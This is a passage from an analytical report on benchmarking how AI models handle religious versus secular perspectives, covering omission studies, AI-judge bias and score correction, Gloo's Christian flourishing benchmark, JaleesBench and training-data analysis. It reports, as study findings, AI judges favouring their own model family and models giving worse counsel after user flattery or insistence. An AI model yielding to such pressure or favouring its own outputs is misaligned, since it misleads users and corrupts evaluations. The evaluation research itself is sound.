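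Researchers should also record which religions an answer names. AllFaith gives the same credit to a model that mentions only Christianity as to one that mentions a different tradition each time. The Wild Hunt's *Study Finds AI Often Omits Religious Perspectives in Ethical Questions* (2026) points out that the study did not examine whether Pagan, Indigenous, Hindu, Buddhist and other non-Abrahamic traditions appeared in the answers. Also, no Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or humanist organisation contributed questions to the study.

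Experts could provide a second standard alongside the public's. Heather Miller Rubens, who directs the Institute for Islamic, Christian, and Jewish Studies, is preparing an interfaith benchmark with 25 to 50 scholars and practitioners, who may be asked what each answer left out. Experts can notice omissions most people would miss, such as a Jewish mourning custom that would help with a particular problem. But people who have spent their careers on religion may find it relevant to almost everything, so a similar panel of secular philosophers and humanist carers should read the same answers.

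Finally, the test should vary the information the model has about the user. AllFaith gave models no background, which Wingate compared to walking up to a librarian and saying only that you are grieving, but many real assistants keep information from earlier conversations. A researcher could begin each question with a sentence saying that the user had just come home from church, a humanist meeting or the gym, then compare the three sets of answers. Good answers might mention a pastor to the first user and a humanist celebrant to the second, and offer the third a choice.

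### Whether models should raise religion unasked

Wingate and colleagues argue that a model should recognise when religion is relevant, without raising it in every answer or assuming that the user is religious. It could describe religious resources as one option, ask whether the user would like a religious perspective, or suggest clergy or prayer. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that he would have been content with a sentence at the end of an answer offering to explore religious perspectives.

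One of their arguments is that between 75% and 80% of the world's people identify with a religion, and many use it to deal with grief, guilt and family trouble. This makes leaving religion out by default harder to defend, but it doesn't show that those people want to hear about it from a chatbot. They also belong to different religions, so even if mentioning religion suits most users, the chatbot may name the wrong one for many of them.

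Wingate also fears what he calls the "gentle erasure" of religion. He told Deseret News that if Google never showed results for Coke, the brand would fade from public consciousness. The comparison is weak for practising believers, who already know about their church, but stronger for someone who left a congregation years ago and has nobody to call. Nobody has yet measured whether leaving religion out of chatbot answers weakens people's religious ties.

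His argument about loneliness seems more persuasive. Models already tell people to talk to friends, family and therapists, and a religious community is another place where someone could find company and practical help, as is a humanist group or a bereavement circle. His argument supports counting how often models direct people to a suitable community, which AllFaith's standard does not do. The answer that mentioned Buddhism received full marks although it did not direct anyone to other people, while the answer that suggested a spiritual advisor received no marks.

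The main worry about chatbots raising religion is proselytising. Wingate accepts that companies may avoid the subject because people could feel that a chatbot was pushing religion at them. Offering religious content is much milder than recommending it, but even an offer may be unwelcome to someone who has left an abusive religious community. A user in distress is also poorly placed to judge whether a suggestion is neutral. DZ Kalman, who interviewed Wingate for Sinai and Synapses, raised the related difficulty that people who want religious content usually want their own religion's. Kalman said developers probably reason that a model should leave religion out until users say what they believe, so that it favours no faith.

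Secular answers can also serve as common ground. A Muslim, a Baptist and an atheist can all use advice to apologise, sleep properly and call a friend without accepting each other's beliefs. The philosopher John Rawls argued similarly that citizens should justify basic laws with reasons that others can reasonably accept. His argument supports leaving religion out of advice less than it may seem to. Rawls also excluded comprehensive secular doctrines, such as utilitarianism as a complete view of life, so an answer that left out religion but recommended Stoicism would not be common ground in his sense. Private advice, unlike law, is also not imposed on anyone, so there is less reason to limit it to what everyone can accept.

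Wingate replies that secular rationalism is a principled stance rather than a neutral one. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion whom Brown interviewed, goes further and says that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI." Whether a particular answer is neutral depends on its content. Telling a widow to eat regularly takes no side on the afterlife, while telling her that death is the end clearly does. GPT-5.4's advice to someone with regrets, to "separate guilt from action", is harder to classify, because a therapist would find it unobjectionable but a Catholic might think that guilt calls for confession.

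Public expectation works least well as a target on factual questions. When a user asked how old the universe is, GPT-5.4 gave the scientific answer of about 13.8 billien years. The paper counts the lack of any mention of creation narratives or young-earth creationism as an omission, because the human expectation score was 0.65. Accuracy should take priority over expectation here, since adding creationist views to an answer about cosmology could suggest that the scientific evidence is in doubt, and a user who wants to know what Genesis teaches can ask. A test of omission should either leave out factual questions or score them separately from requests for guidance.

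The researchers object that developers seem to have no deliberate policy on religion, since the published documents that guide models' behaviour at OpenAI and Anthropic barely mention it. They don't claim that the omissions reveal hostility to religion. Wingate said he would accept a clear policy even if he disagreed with it. Asking for one is reasonable whichever default one prefers, because outsiders can test whether a model follows a stated rule, such as "offer religious perspectives on grief but not on tax".

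The Wild Hunt objects that nobody knows whether mentioning religion makes advice better or worse. Researchers could help answer this by randomly adding a sentence offering religious and humanist perspectives to half of a model's answers about grief or loneliness. A month later, they could ask users whether they had talked to anyone, found the advice helpful, or felt pressured. If religious users benefited and others hardly noticed the sentence, the case for including it would be strong. If many users felt pressured, it would be better to wait for them to raise the subject.

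The Wild Hunt also asks whether AI should give ethical guidance at all, since it has no lived experience and bears no moral responsibility for its advice. Wingate has some sympathy with this view and doesn't ask AI for life advice himself. But he told Sinai and Synapses that the view may be "a luxury belief", because he has a family and a congregation to turn to, and some of the people whose questions he studied may have neither.

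## Scoring with AI judges and comparing the scores

An AI judge can score the thousands of answers in a full comparison of religious and secular positions while experts check a sample. This check is essential because a judge that scores one side slightly too generously can create a false gap between the religious and secular scores or hide a real one.

### Building the judge

The judge needs a written rubric with a separate score for each quality. The judge in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* only had to detect whether an answer mentioned religion, which is easy. Deciding whether an answer states Thomist doctrine correctly takes knowledge the judge may lack, so the researcher should supply the relevant passages from Aquinas and a note on where Thomists disagree.

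It is safer to ask an AI judge for one score at a time, because a good impression of an answer's style may also raise its score for fidelity. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay scoring, initially found that the effect was at least as strong in AI judges as in trained human raters. When it compared both on the same scoring scheme, it did not find a clearly stronger effect in the AI judges.

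Scored examples show the judge what each score means, but they can also affect how often it gives that score. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), researchers varied the share of acceptable answers in a judge's examples. When most examples were acceptable, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. When most were unacceptable, it stayed close to the consensus, although the researchers tried only one such set of examples per dataset. If the Christian examples are mostly good and the humanist examples mostly poor, the judge may therefore pass too many Christian answers. Both sides should have the same number of examples at each score.

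Using several judge models helps expose the preferences of any one of them. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers in pairs. Each family favoured its own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers also reversed the judges' verdict in 55% of pairs, so a judge that compares answers should see each pair in both orders.

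Adding judges does not make a result much more reliable if they all make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested majority votes among judges of the same kind. Predictions that treated the judges' errors as independent missed the vote's actual accuracy by a median of 8 to 9 points, while predictions that allowed for shared errors missed by less than one. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) likewise warns that AI judges can agree with each other without agreeing with people.

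Each tradition and each language therefore needs its own sample of answers scored by qualified people. Atif and colleagues chose GPT-4o over Claude 3.5 Haiku as their judge because it agreed better with human annotators, but its agreement was lower in Arabic than in English. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) checked its judge on 200 answers, balanced between the two languages, and found 79% agreement with people. The human annotators also often disagreed with each other (Cohen's kappa was only 0.51), so some of the judge's apparent errors are probably disputes about the right score.

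### Why a judge may share the bias under test

Language models learn from much the same text, so a judge may have the same gaps in its knowledge as the model it scores. In the Berkeley study, ChatGPT presented one school's rule on abortion as the rule of Islam. A judge that had learned the same simplification would mark that answer correct. Errors like this make a judge's scores too high, especially for traditions it has learned poorly.

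A judge can also be too harsh on religious answers. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EVALUESTEER*, gave AI judges and reward models (models that score answers during training) pairs of answers that differed in values or style. When given no information about the user, the judges and reward models showed "strong secular value leanings" and preferred long, confident answers. "Secular" here follows the World Values Survey, which contrasts secular-rational values with traditional ones such as religion, family and deference to authority. A preference for secular-rational values does not prove that a judge would mark down an accurate account of Aquinas, but it is a good reason to check.

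Telling the judge which perspective to take helps, and short, relevant instructions help most. When Ghate and colleagues supplied a full profile of about 200 statements of a user's values, along with style preferences, the best model picked the right answer about 75% of the time, up from 42% with no information about the user. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. That figure is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 always chose correctly when given just those statements. Even so, a judge of Catholic answers will probably do better with three relevant paragraphs of the catechism than with all of it.

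Judges also differ on religious questions. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) surveyed eight models on human nature, knowledge and reality. The models agreed on about half of the positions, but whether morality has a transcendent source was among their largest disagreements. Two judges could therefore score a divine-command argument differently because they tend to affirm different positions, regardless of the argument's quality. The survey did not ask the models to grade anything, so this is only a possibility.

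*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026), however, compared models' labels with those of people from different demographic groups in three datasets and found fairly similar error rates across groups. None of the 21 tests showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Researchers should therefore measure a judge's bias for each tradition rather than assume that the judge is biased.

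### Correcting the scores

As an invented example, suppose an AI judge scores several thousand answers from 1 to 5, and religious answers average 3.9 while secular ones average 3.8. Panels of adherents then score a random sample of each.

| | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all answers | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Judge's average, sample | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Panel's average, sample | 3.2 | 3.8 |
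| Judge's excess generosity | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The correction subtracts the judge's excess generosity from its average for all the answers:

religious: 3.9 − (3.8 − 3.2) = 3.3

secular: 3.8 − (3.9 − 3.8) = 3.7

Correcting each side separately turns the religious answers' lead of 0.1 into a deficit of 0.4. Subtracting the judge's average overscoring of 0.35 from both scores would still leave the religious answers ahead, 3.55 to 3.45. A statistic for overall agreement can also hide the problem. In the study by Israelsen and colleagues, the judge agreed closely with human raters overall but scored one model's answers 0.8 points too high.

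The corrected gap is uncertain because the samples are small. If the differences between the judge's scores and the panel's have a standard deviation of 1, and each panel scores 100 answers, the margin of error on the gap is

1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28

The gap then lies between −0.68 and −0.12, so we can be fairly confident that it is negative. With only 25 answers per panel, the margin of error is 0.55 and the interval includes zero.

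Uncorrected scores from AI judges have ranked real models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimate of the judge's error rates increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Correcting each model's scores with its own human-scored sample correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and Fiedler advises researchers in that situation to weaken their claims rather than look for a better formula.

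For pass-or-fail verdicts, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends a correction that uses the share of good answers the judge passes (sensitivity) and the share of bad answers it fails (specificity).

true share = (share passed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose half of a model's Christian answers and half of its humanist answers are faithful. The judge passes 90% of the faithful answers in both groups, but fails 70% of the unfaithful Christian answers and 90% of the unfaithful humanist ones. It will pass 60% of the Christian answers and 50% of the humanist ones, a ten-point gap that comes entirely from the judge. The formula corrects the 60% to (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 50%.

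This correction needs many human scores. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but the true share in that example works out to zero. Using the same formula for the Christian answers above, I get about 640, even with unlimited AI-scored answers. Those 640 human scores alone would give a narrower interval, ±3.9 points instead of ±5. A judge this weak adds nothing when researchers use it this way, though other methods can give its scores less weight.

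*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) extends the idea to many groups at once by treating each bias as a systematic error on an identifiable group of answers. Religious and secular answers could be two of the groups, and each school within them could be its own group. But in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, rescaling a judge's scores with fewer than about 40 to 80 human-scored items made the scores less accurate.

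### Gloo's Christian flourishing benchmark

The best-known comparison of a general and a religious standard comes from Gloo, an American company that sells technology to churches and other religious organisations. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, April 2026) reports scores for 20 models on 807 questions. About 43% of the questions had fixed answers. For the rest, AI judges playing experts in seven areas of life scored the answers against a rubric, once by general criteria for human flourishing and once by Christian ones. The average score was 78 out of 100 by the general criteria and 61 by the Christian ones.

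| Area | General score | Christian score | Fall | Fall in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith | 79 | 48 | 31 | 30 |
| Happiness | 82 | 61 | 21 | 16 |
| Meaning | 74 | 55 | 19 | 15 |
| Finances | 83 | 67 | 16 | 12 |
| Relationships | 84 | 73 | 11 | 9 |
| Character | 66 | 56 | 10 | 9 |
| Health | 80 | 75 | 5 | 6 |

Every model's score fell, by 10 to 22 points. Faith contributed the most to the drop, but scores in the other six areas still fell by about 14 points on average.

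Skytland and colleagues attribute the fall to "procedural secularism", a pattern in which answers avoid metaphysical or theological commitments, put individual autonomy and subjective well-being first, and rely on therapeutic language or moral consensus. In one of their examples, a user is struggling to forgive a friend. A typical answer recommends journaling and therapy and says that forgiveness often benefits the person who forgives. The answer they prefer cites the Letter to the Ephesians, describes forgiveness as a reflection of God's grace, and suggests prayer and a pastor or counsellor. Both answers add that forgiving does not require reconciliation.

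Skytland and colleagues did not ask for a Christian answer in their prompts because they wanted to test what models say by default. They acknowledge that models can write as Christians when asked, so the faith score of 48 does not measure how well models know Christianity. They leave open how much the scores would rise if the prompts told models to answer as Christians. Graham and Noble's ethics scores rose sharply when the prompt named Christianity, which suggests that the increase could be large.

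Experts reviewed the questions, but the researchers have not yet checked the judges' scores against human scores. They report similar rankings from two judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. This agreement is a weak check, since both are OpenAI models and GPT-4o-mini was also one of the 20 models under test.

Gloo has a commercial interest in the result because it offers products meant to close the gap it measures. The company reported that only one model scored higher on the Christian criteria than on the general ones in December 2025, and that model was a version of DeepSeek-R1 with Gloo's own guardrails. Gloo's interest makes an independent check of the judges more important, though it does not make the scores wrong.

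### The June 2026 update

Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) extended the test to 36 models. The average Christian score rose in six of the seven areas, but Gloo says the most plausible explanation is the change in the list of models. The retests support this explanation, because the average Christian score across the seven areas rose from about 62 to 65 overall but fell from 65.8 to 64.4 for the five models that Gloo reports retesting.

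It is hard to explain why GPT-5.2 dropped 17 points between the two sets of criteria in the April paper, from 83 to 66, but only four in June, from 82 to 78. Gloo does not list GPT-5.2 among the retested models or comment on the difference. Claude Opus 4.5, which is also missing from that list, had a gap of 19 points both times.

The judges may have changed as well. The judge for faith marked 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers in other areas as relevant to faith in December, and 39% in June. Gloo writes that it does not know why, and that changes to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are outside its control. A researcher can detect such drift by having the judge rescore the same stored answers in every round. But drift in the judges cannot easily explain why GPT-5.1's accuracy on the fixed-answer questions about character fell from 83% to 37%, so something else must have changed, perhaps the model itself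 or the way the software read its answers.

Favouritism doesn't explain very well why OpenAI's models had the smallest falls in June, even though the judges were also OpenAI models. A judge biased towards its own family equally under both rubrics would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. With the same judges in December, the scores of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 fell by 15 to 17 points, close to the average.

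### What a fall between two rubrics can show

The general and Christian scores come from different rubrics, which explains some of the drop between them. Skytland and colleagues write that the Christian criteria add constraints. An answer that recommends a sensible budget can fully meet the general standard for finances and still lose points on the Christian one because it does not mention stewardship. The paper calls the Christian rubric "stricter" in one place and denies in another that it is best understood that way. If it is stricter, scores would probably have dropped whatever the models' outlook.

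The rubric is also unclear about how much explicit religion it requires. According to the paper, an answer can score highly without citing scripture if it reflects Christian moral reasoning. However, the paper also attributes the low scores partly to a recurring pattern of answers that are consistent with Christian values but lack theological grounding.

A humanist rubric and a Buddhist one, applied to the same answers, would show whether the fall has anything to do with secularism. Adherents should also answer the questions, to show what score a good answer can get on each rubric. Here is an invented result:

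| Rubric | Models' default answers | Adherents' answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 61 | 85 | 24 |
| Buddhist | 58 | 83 | 25 |
| Humanist | 72 | 82 | 10 |

This pattern would support the diagnosis, because the models' default answers come much closer to the humanist standard than to either religious standard. If the humanist gap were also 24 points, the models would be failing to reason from any tradition, and it would be wrong to call their default answers secular.

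The second outcome is quite possible. The typical answer about forgiveness neither appeals to God nor gives a humanist argument. A humanist might say that people can change, and that judging someone forever by their worst act denies this. A rubric that required such reasons would also give a low score to an answer that recommends journaling and therapy. Skytland and colleagues propose benchmarks for other traditions as future work. Until someone builds them, the 17-point fall shows only that default answers seldom meet Gloo's Christian criteria.

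### JaleesBench

*JaleesBench*, which Waleed Kadous and Benjamin Olsen published in August 2026, does vary what the model knows about the user. It measures whether a model is good spiritual company for a Muslim. The name comes from a saying of Muhammad that compares a good companion to a perfume seller, whose scent rubs off on others, and a bad one to a man working a blacksmith's bellows, who may burn their clothes.

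The 140 scenarios come from *Riyad al-Salihin*, a thirteenth-century collection of Quranic verses and reports about Muhammad, arranged by virtue. In one, a user wants help writing a message to their team about a coworker who takes credit for the user's work. After the first answer, the user applies one of six kinds of pressure, such as flattery, insistence or a misquoted religious ruling. Judges then place the answer in one of five bands, from −1 for harmful company to +1 for counsel in the Prophet's manner. Judges receive the verses and reports for each scenario, so they do not have to rely on their own idea of Islam.

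The researchers ran every scenario with three framings. The prompt either left out the user's faith, identified the user as a practising Muslim, or did so and added a one-page guide to good companionship. They tested eight systems in 20,160 conversations. The scores below are for the answers after the pressure, with margins of error of up to about 0.1.

| System | Faith unstated | Faith stated | With guide |
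|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari, an Islamic assistant | +0.48 | +0.53 | +0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.28 | +0.73 | +0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.23 | +0.65 | +0.84 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.18 | +0.38 | +0.81 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | −0.21 | +0.31 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −0.26 | +0.28 | +0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.34 | +0.26 | +0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.48 | −0.13 | +0.12 |

Stating the user's faith raised each general model's score by 0.34 to 0.60, so most of these models could evidently give much better Islamic counsel than they gave by default. Gloo's benchmark cannot separate ability from default behaviour in this way because it has no version in which the user is openly Christian.

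Advice with a negative score in the first column may still be good by another standard. In one scenario, a user wanted to cut off a chronically critical mother, and GPT-5.5 wrote the message. It scored −1 because Islam treats ties with parents as binding. A secular therapist might have considered the same message reasonable.

The systems gave worse answers after most kinds of pressure, particularly insistence and personal appeals. The stronger systems improved after a misquoted ruling, and Kadous and Olsen conclude that these systems checked the quotation. But in the scenario about the mother, the misquoted ruling includes the claim that Islam supports breaking off contact, which suggests that the user is Muslim. That information alone raised scores in the rest of the study, so it could also explain the improvement. Examining the effect of misquoted rulings when the user's faith was already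 stated would help to separate the two explanations.

Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored every answer. They chose the same band 66% of the time and were within one band 85% of the time. Opus scored all eight systems higher than Gemini did, by an average of 0.22. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the gap was 0.37, one of the largest. If that gap is the same when the user's faith is unstated, Sonnet's +0.23 in that condition is the average of roughly +0.42 from Opus and +0.05 from Gemini. The researchers do not treat this as proof of favouritism, because the judges differed even more over Qwen, which is related to neither of them.

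Kadous also helped develop Ansari, the system that came first when the user's faith was unstated. But the paper reports some results that are unflattering to Ansari, including that Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model Ansari runs on, scored slightly higher than Ansari when given the one-page guide. No panel of scholars has yet reviewed the scenarios or the judges' scores, and the researchers say this must happen before anyone uses the benchmark to say what good counsel is.

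### A judge that checks its sources

An AI judge can also look up the sources that an answer cites. In *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Ansari and Fanar write essays on 50 titles from Islamic blogs. An agent built on OpenAI's o3 scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six criteria, using web search and a tool that retrieves Quran verses. Another agent compared the three essays on each title and named the best and worst on four qualities.

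| | GPT-4o | Ansari | Fanar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 3.90 | 3.79 | 3.04 |
| Islamic accuracy | 3.93 | 3.68 | 2.76 |
| Use of citations | 3.38 | 3.32 | 1.82 |
| "Best" verdicts, out of 200 | 84 | 116 | 0 |

One agent scored GPT-4o higher than Ansari for Islamic accuracy, but the comparing agent picked Ansari as the most accurate on 42 of the 50 titles. Both agents put Fanar last, so the method seems good enough to find a weak system but not to rank two similar ones.

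Looking up sources works well for checking quotations. The scoring agent found, for example, that an essay had attributed "There is no compulsion in religion" to the wrong verse. Lookup is riskier for rulings, because the agent may repeat the position of whichever website it finds. One essay said that Islam does not explicitly forbid birthday celebrations. The agent only partly confirmed this, because IslamQA, a website known for strict rulings, forbids them. Other Muslim scholars permit them, so a faithful answer would report the disagreement.

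Mushtaq and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used an OpenAI model to judge another OpenAI model, included only 50 titles, and did not test Fanar in Arabic, its main language. One person reviewed the agents' output and changed nothing. The researchers recommend using AI judges from several companies and panels of three to five scholars from different schools.

### Checks before comparing religious and secular scores

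None of these studies shows that models give worse religious answers than secular ones, because none scored both kinds by equivalent standards. To show this, a study would have to rule out several other explanations for a gap in scores.

The rubrics may differ in difficulty. Each criterion in one rubric should have a counterpart in the other, so if a Christian answer needs a reason from scripture or church teaching, a humanist answer should need a reason from humanist thought. Adherents of each position can then write a weak, a competent and a strong answer to the same question. If the strong Christian answer gets 3.5 and the strong humanist answer gets 4.5, the Christian rubric is probably harder.

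One panel may also be stricter than the other. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method that places the severity of raters and the difficulty of criteria on a common scale. It can separate a strict panel from poor answers only if both panels score some of the same answers. For example, Christians and humanists could both score 20 accounts of Buddhist ethics against a summary by Buddhist scholars. If the humanists' scores were 0.3 points higher, their leniency could explain most of the corrected gap of 0.4 in the earlier example. But people may be stricter about their own tradition than about someone else's, so shared answers don't fully solve the problem.

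Human baselines help to correct for both problems. The table adds invented ones to the earlier example.

| | Religious | Secular |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw average | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Corrected average | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Answers written by adherents | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Model's shortfall | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The model's religious answers had higher raw scores than its secular ones but lower corrected scores. The religious answers are again slightly better than the secular ones when both are measured against what adherents write.

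The last step is to calculate an interval for the difference between the shortfalls, which is 0.1. Suppose each panel also scored 100 answers by adherents, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Each shortfall then combines the uncertainty of the corrected average with that of the baseline, and the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(2 × (1/100 + 0.64/100)) = 0.35

The interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.45. The study could therefore rule out a difference of half a point in either direction, but not show whether the model represents religious or secular positions better. To reduce the margin to 0.1, the panels would have to score about twelve times as many answers.

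## Looking for causes in training data and later training

If a study found that a model represents religious reasoning worse than secular reasoning, or the reverse, the model's developers would want to know whether the cause lies in pretraining or post-training, because the remedy depends on it. For example, adding more Thomist text to the pretraining data would do little for a model that already argues well as a Thomist when asked but gives generic advice by default.

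### What an unequal supply of text could mean

Training texts on different traditions can differ in number, language, age and standpoint. A model may have seen a hundred pages on utilitarianism for every page on Mennonite ethics. Most classical works of Islamic law are in Arabic. Aquinas, Calvin, Kant and Mill are out of copyright and easy to find online, while much of what Eleonore Stump, John Frame and Christine Korsgaard have written is still in copyright, so a model could learn more from a school's founders than from its living defenders. Texts are also written from different standpoints. An encyclopedia entry describes what Calvinists believe, while in a sermon a Calvinist may answer a doubter.

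Scripture shows why raw counts mislead. The King James Bible comes to roughly a million tokens, the words and word fragments in which developers measure text. Ten thousand copies contain ten billion tokens and no more argument than one copy. Here are invented page counts for two schools:

| | Copies of founding texts | Outsiders' descriptions | Adherents' arguments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
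| Religious school | 800,000 | 180,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Secular school | 10,000 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 100,000 |

The religious school has ten times as many pages, but the secular school has twice as many pages of argument, which probably matter more for depth.

Developers also delete most duplicates before training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the process for an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Deleting exact copies reduced 38.7 billion web pages to 12.8 billion, and deleting near-copies left 9.8 billion. The developers then cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one occurrence of each. Psalm 23 in the King James Version is nearly 600 characters long, so a sermon that quotes it in full could lose the psalm and keep the preacher's comments. Anyone who counts pages before these deletions will overstate how much scripture the model was trained on.

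### How much web text concerns religion

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text into 24 topics. They had a large model label sample pages, then trained a small classifier to imitate it. The religion topic, which includes spirituality, made up 4.8% of the text. Philosophy falls under "Literature", along with literary criticism, linguistics and related subjects, and that whole topic made up 4.9%.

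The amounts of religious and secular reasoning in the text may differ despite the near-tie. Philosophy is only part of the 4.9%, so the web probably contains much more about religion than about academic philosophy. But the classifier gives each page a single topic, so a secular argument about euthanasia may count as politics or health. The religion figure is also approximate. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of non-religious text as religion, those errors would make up about a fifth of the religious share.

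Developers then filter the text for quality. Wettig and colleagues found that two popular filters increased the share of text about religion.

| Share of text (%) | Religion | Literature, including philosophy | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned web text | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| After the FineWeb-Edu filter | 8.1 | 5.9 | 15.8 |
| After the DCLM-fasttext filter | 5.7 | 7.7 | 8.4 |
| Mix tuned to two benchmarks | 3.2 | 1.3 | 25.5 |

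FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. The researchers used these scores to filter the text and kept 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or about 15%, but their figures imply that they kept about a quarter of the religious text.

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext both favour religious pages, but they could still keep quite different kinds of religious writing. FineWeb-Edu raised the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. It cut the share of personal blogs from 22.9% to 16.2% and of comment sections from 8.3% to 4.4%. These figures cover all topics together. If religious pages followed the same pattern, a model trained on the filtered text would get more writing about religion but proportionally less of believers talking and arguing. DCLM-fasttext, which selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations,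 raised the share of both blogs and comment sections.

The last row of the table comes from a different method. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixes of topics and used the results to predict the best mix for two benchmarks, MMLU (an exam in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense). The predicted mix cut religion by a third and literature by almost three-quarters. The researchers warn that such predictions are sensitive to noise. Even so, the share of religion in text from a single crawl ranges from 3.2% to 8.1%, depending on choices that developers made for other reasons. *Olmo 3* used a similar method, dividing its web text into 480 groups by topic and quality and searching for the mix that did best on benchmarks.

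### Counting by tradition and language

A single figure for all religious text can't show whether there is enough on Buddhism. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025) labelled 23.6 billion web pages in *Essential-Web v1.0* using a finer scheme, modelled on library classification, that separates religion from philosophy and psychology. They also released a one-trillion-token sample sorted by the first two digits of the subject code.

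The scheme is meant to be compatible with the Dewey Decimal system, which gives ethics its own code (170). Dewey gives most of its religious codes to Christianity and puts all other religions in the 290s, with Buddhism and Hinduism together at 294. A researcher could therefore compare the number of pages on ethics and Christian theology with little extra work, but would need another classifier to count Buddhist pages. Finer labels are also less reliable. Cohen's kappa between the model that labelled the training examples and two stronger models was 0.88 for the first digit, 0.81 for the second and 0.64 for the third.

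Essential-Web and the web text behind Olmo 3 were filtered to keep only English pages, so neither can be used to measure how well other languages are covered. For Essential-Web, this step removed 51% of the pages left after earlier filtering. An Arabic legal commentary or a Hebrew ruling can enter such a corpus only in translation or as a stray quotation. A model trained on it would probably do badly on Islamic law in Arabic. But this can't be used to explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Arabic, because OpenAI does not publish what that model was trained on.

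### Matching scores to amounts of text

The weakest test of whether training data matters is to compare the amount of text about each school with the quality of a model's answers. For the twelve schools in the sample design, a researcher could count pages of each kind and correlate the counts with the panels' scores. With only twelve schools, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be unlikely to arise by chance. It would be informative if the number of pages of argument predicted the depth of the answers but the number of copies of scripture did not.

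Atif and colleagues suspected that models do better on Hanafi law because the web contains more Hanafi material. Counting web pages on each of the four Sunni schools would test this only weakly, because the ranking by pages would exactly match the ranking by accuracy one time in 24 by chance.

The main problem is that well-documented schools differ from obscure ones in other ways. They have more students, clearer textbooks and more experts to correct a benchmark's reference answers, any of which could raise their scores. A larger sample would not remove this problem.

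### Tracing answers to their sources

If the training text is public, a researcher can search it for the documents behind a particular answer. Suppose an open model repeats an error that ChatGPT made in the Berkeley study, presenting one school's 120-day rule on abortion as the rule of Islam. The researcher could look for pages in the training text that state the rule. If most of them attribute it to Islam as a whole, the model probably learned the error from them. If most name the school, the model left out that detail.

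Finding a model's answer in a training document doesn't prove that the document caused it, since thousands of pages may contain the same sentence. *Influence functions* provide better evidence by estimating how the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted slightly more in training. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used this method and found that the most influential documents for factual questions often contained the answer. The most influential documents for mathematical questions usually did not, but they showed how to carry out similar steps.

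If religious and philosophical questions work the same way, fidelity and depth have different sources. A model would learn which school holds the 120-day rule from pages that mention it, but it could learn how to answer objections by training on arguments of many kinds. A good Thomist answer might then depend partly on court judgments and essays on Kant, and counting Thomist pages would not reveal this. Influence estimates are approximate, take a lot of computation, and require access to both the model's weights and its training text, so outside researchers can't make them for GPT or Claude.

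### Training further and measuring again

The strongest of the three tests is to change the training text and measure the effect. A researcher could train several copies of an open model, each on a different text of the same length, and have panels score the copies' answers to the same Thomist and Kantian questions.

| Added text | What higher Thomist scores would suggest |
|---|---|
| Modern Thomist arguments and replies to objections | The model benefits from Thomist argument |
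| Aquinas's own works | The founding texts are enough |
| Encyclopedia articles about Thomism | Description is enough |
| Kantian arguments | Careful argument of any kind helps |
| Recipes | Further training itself helps |

If Thomist arguments raised the depth of Thomist answers by 0.6 points and Kantian arguments raised it by 0.5, only 0.1 points could be attributed to the Thomist content. Without the Kantian arguments for comparison, the researcher would have attributed all 0.6 points to that content.

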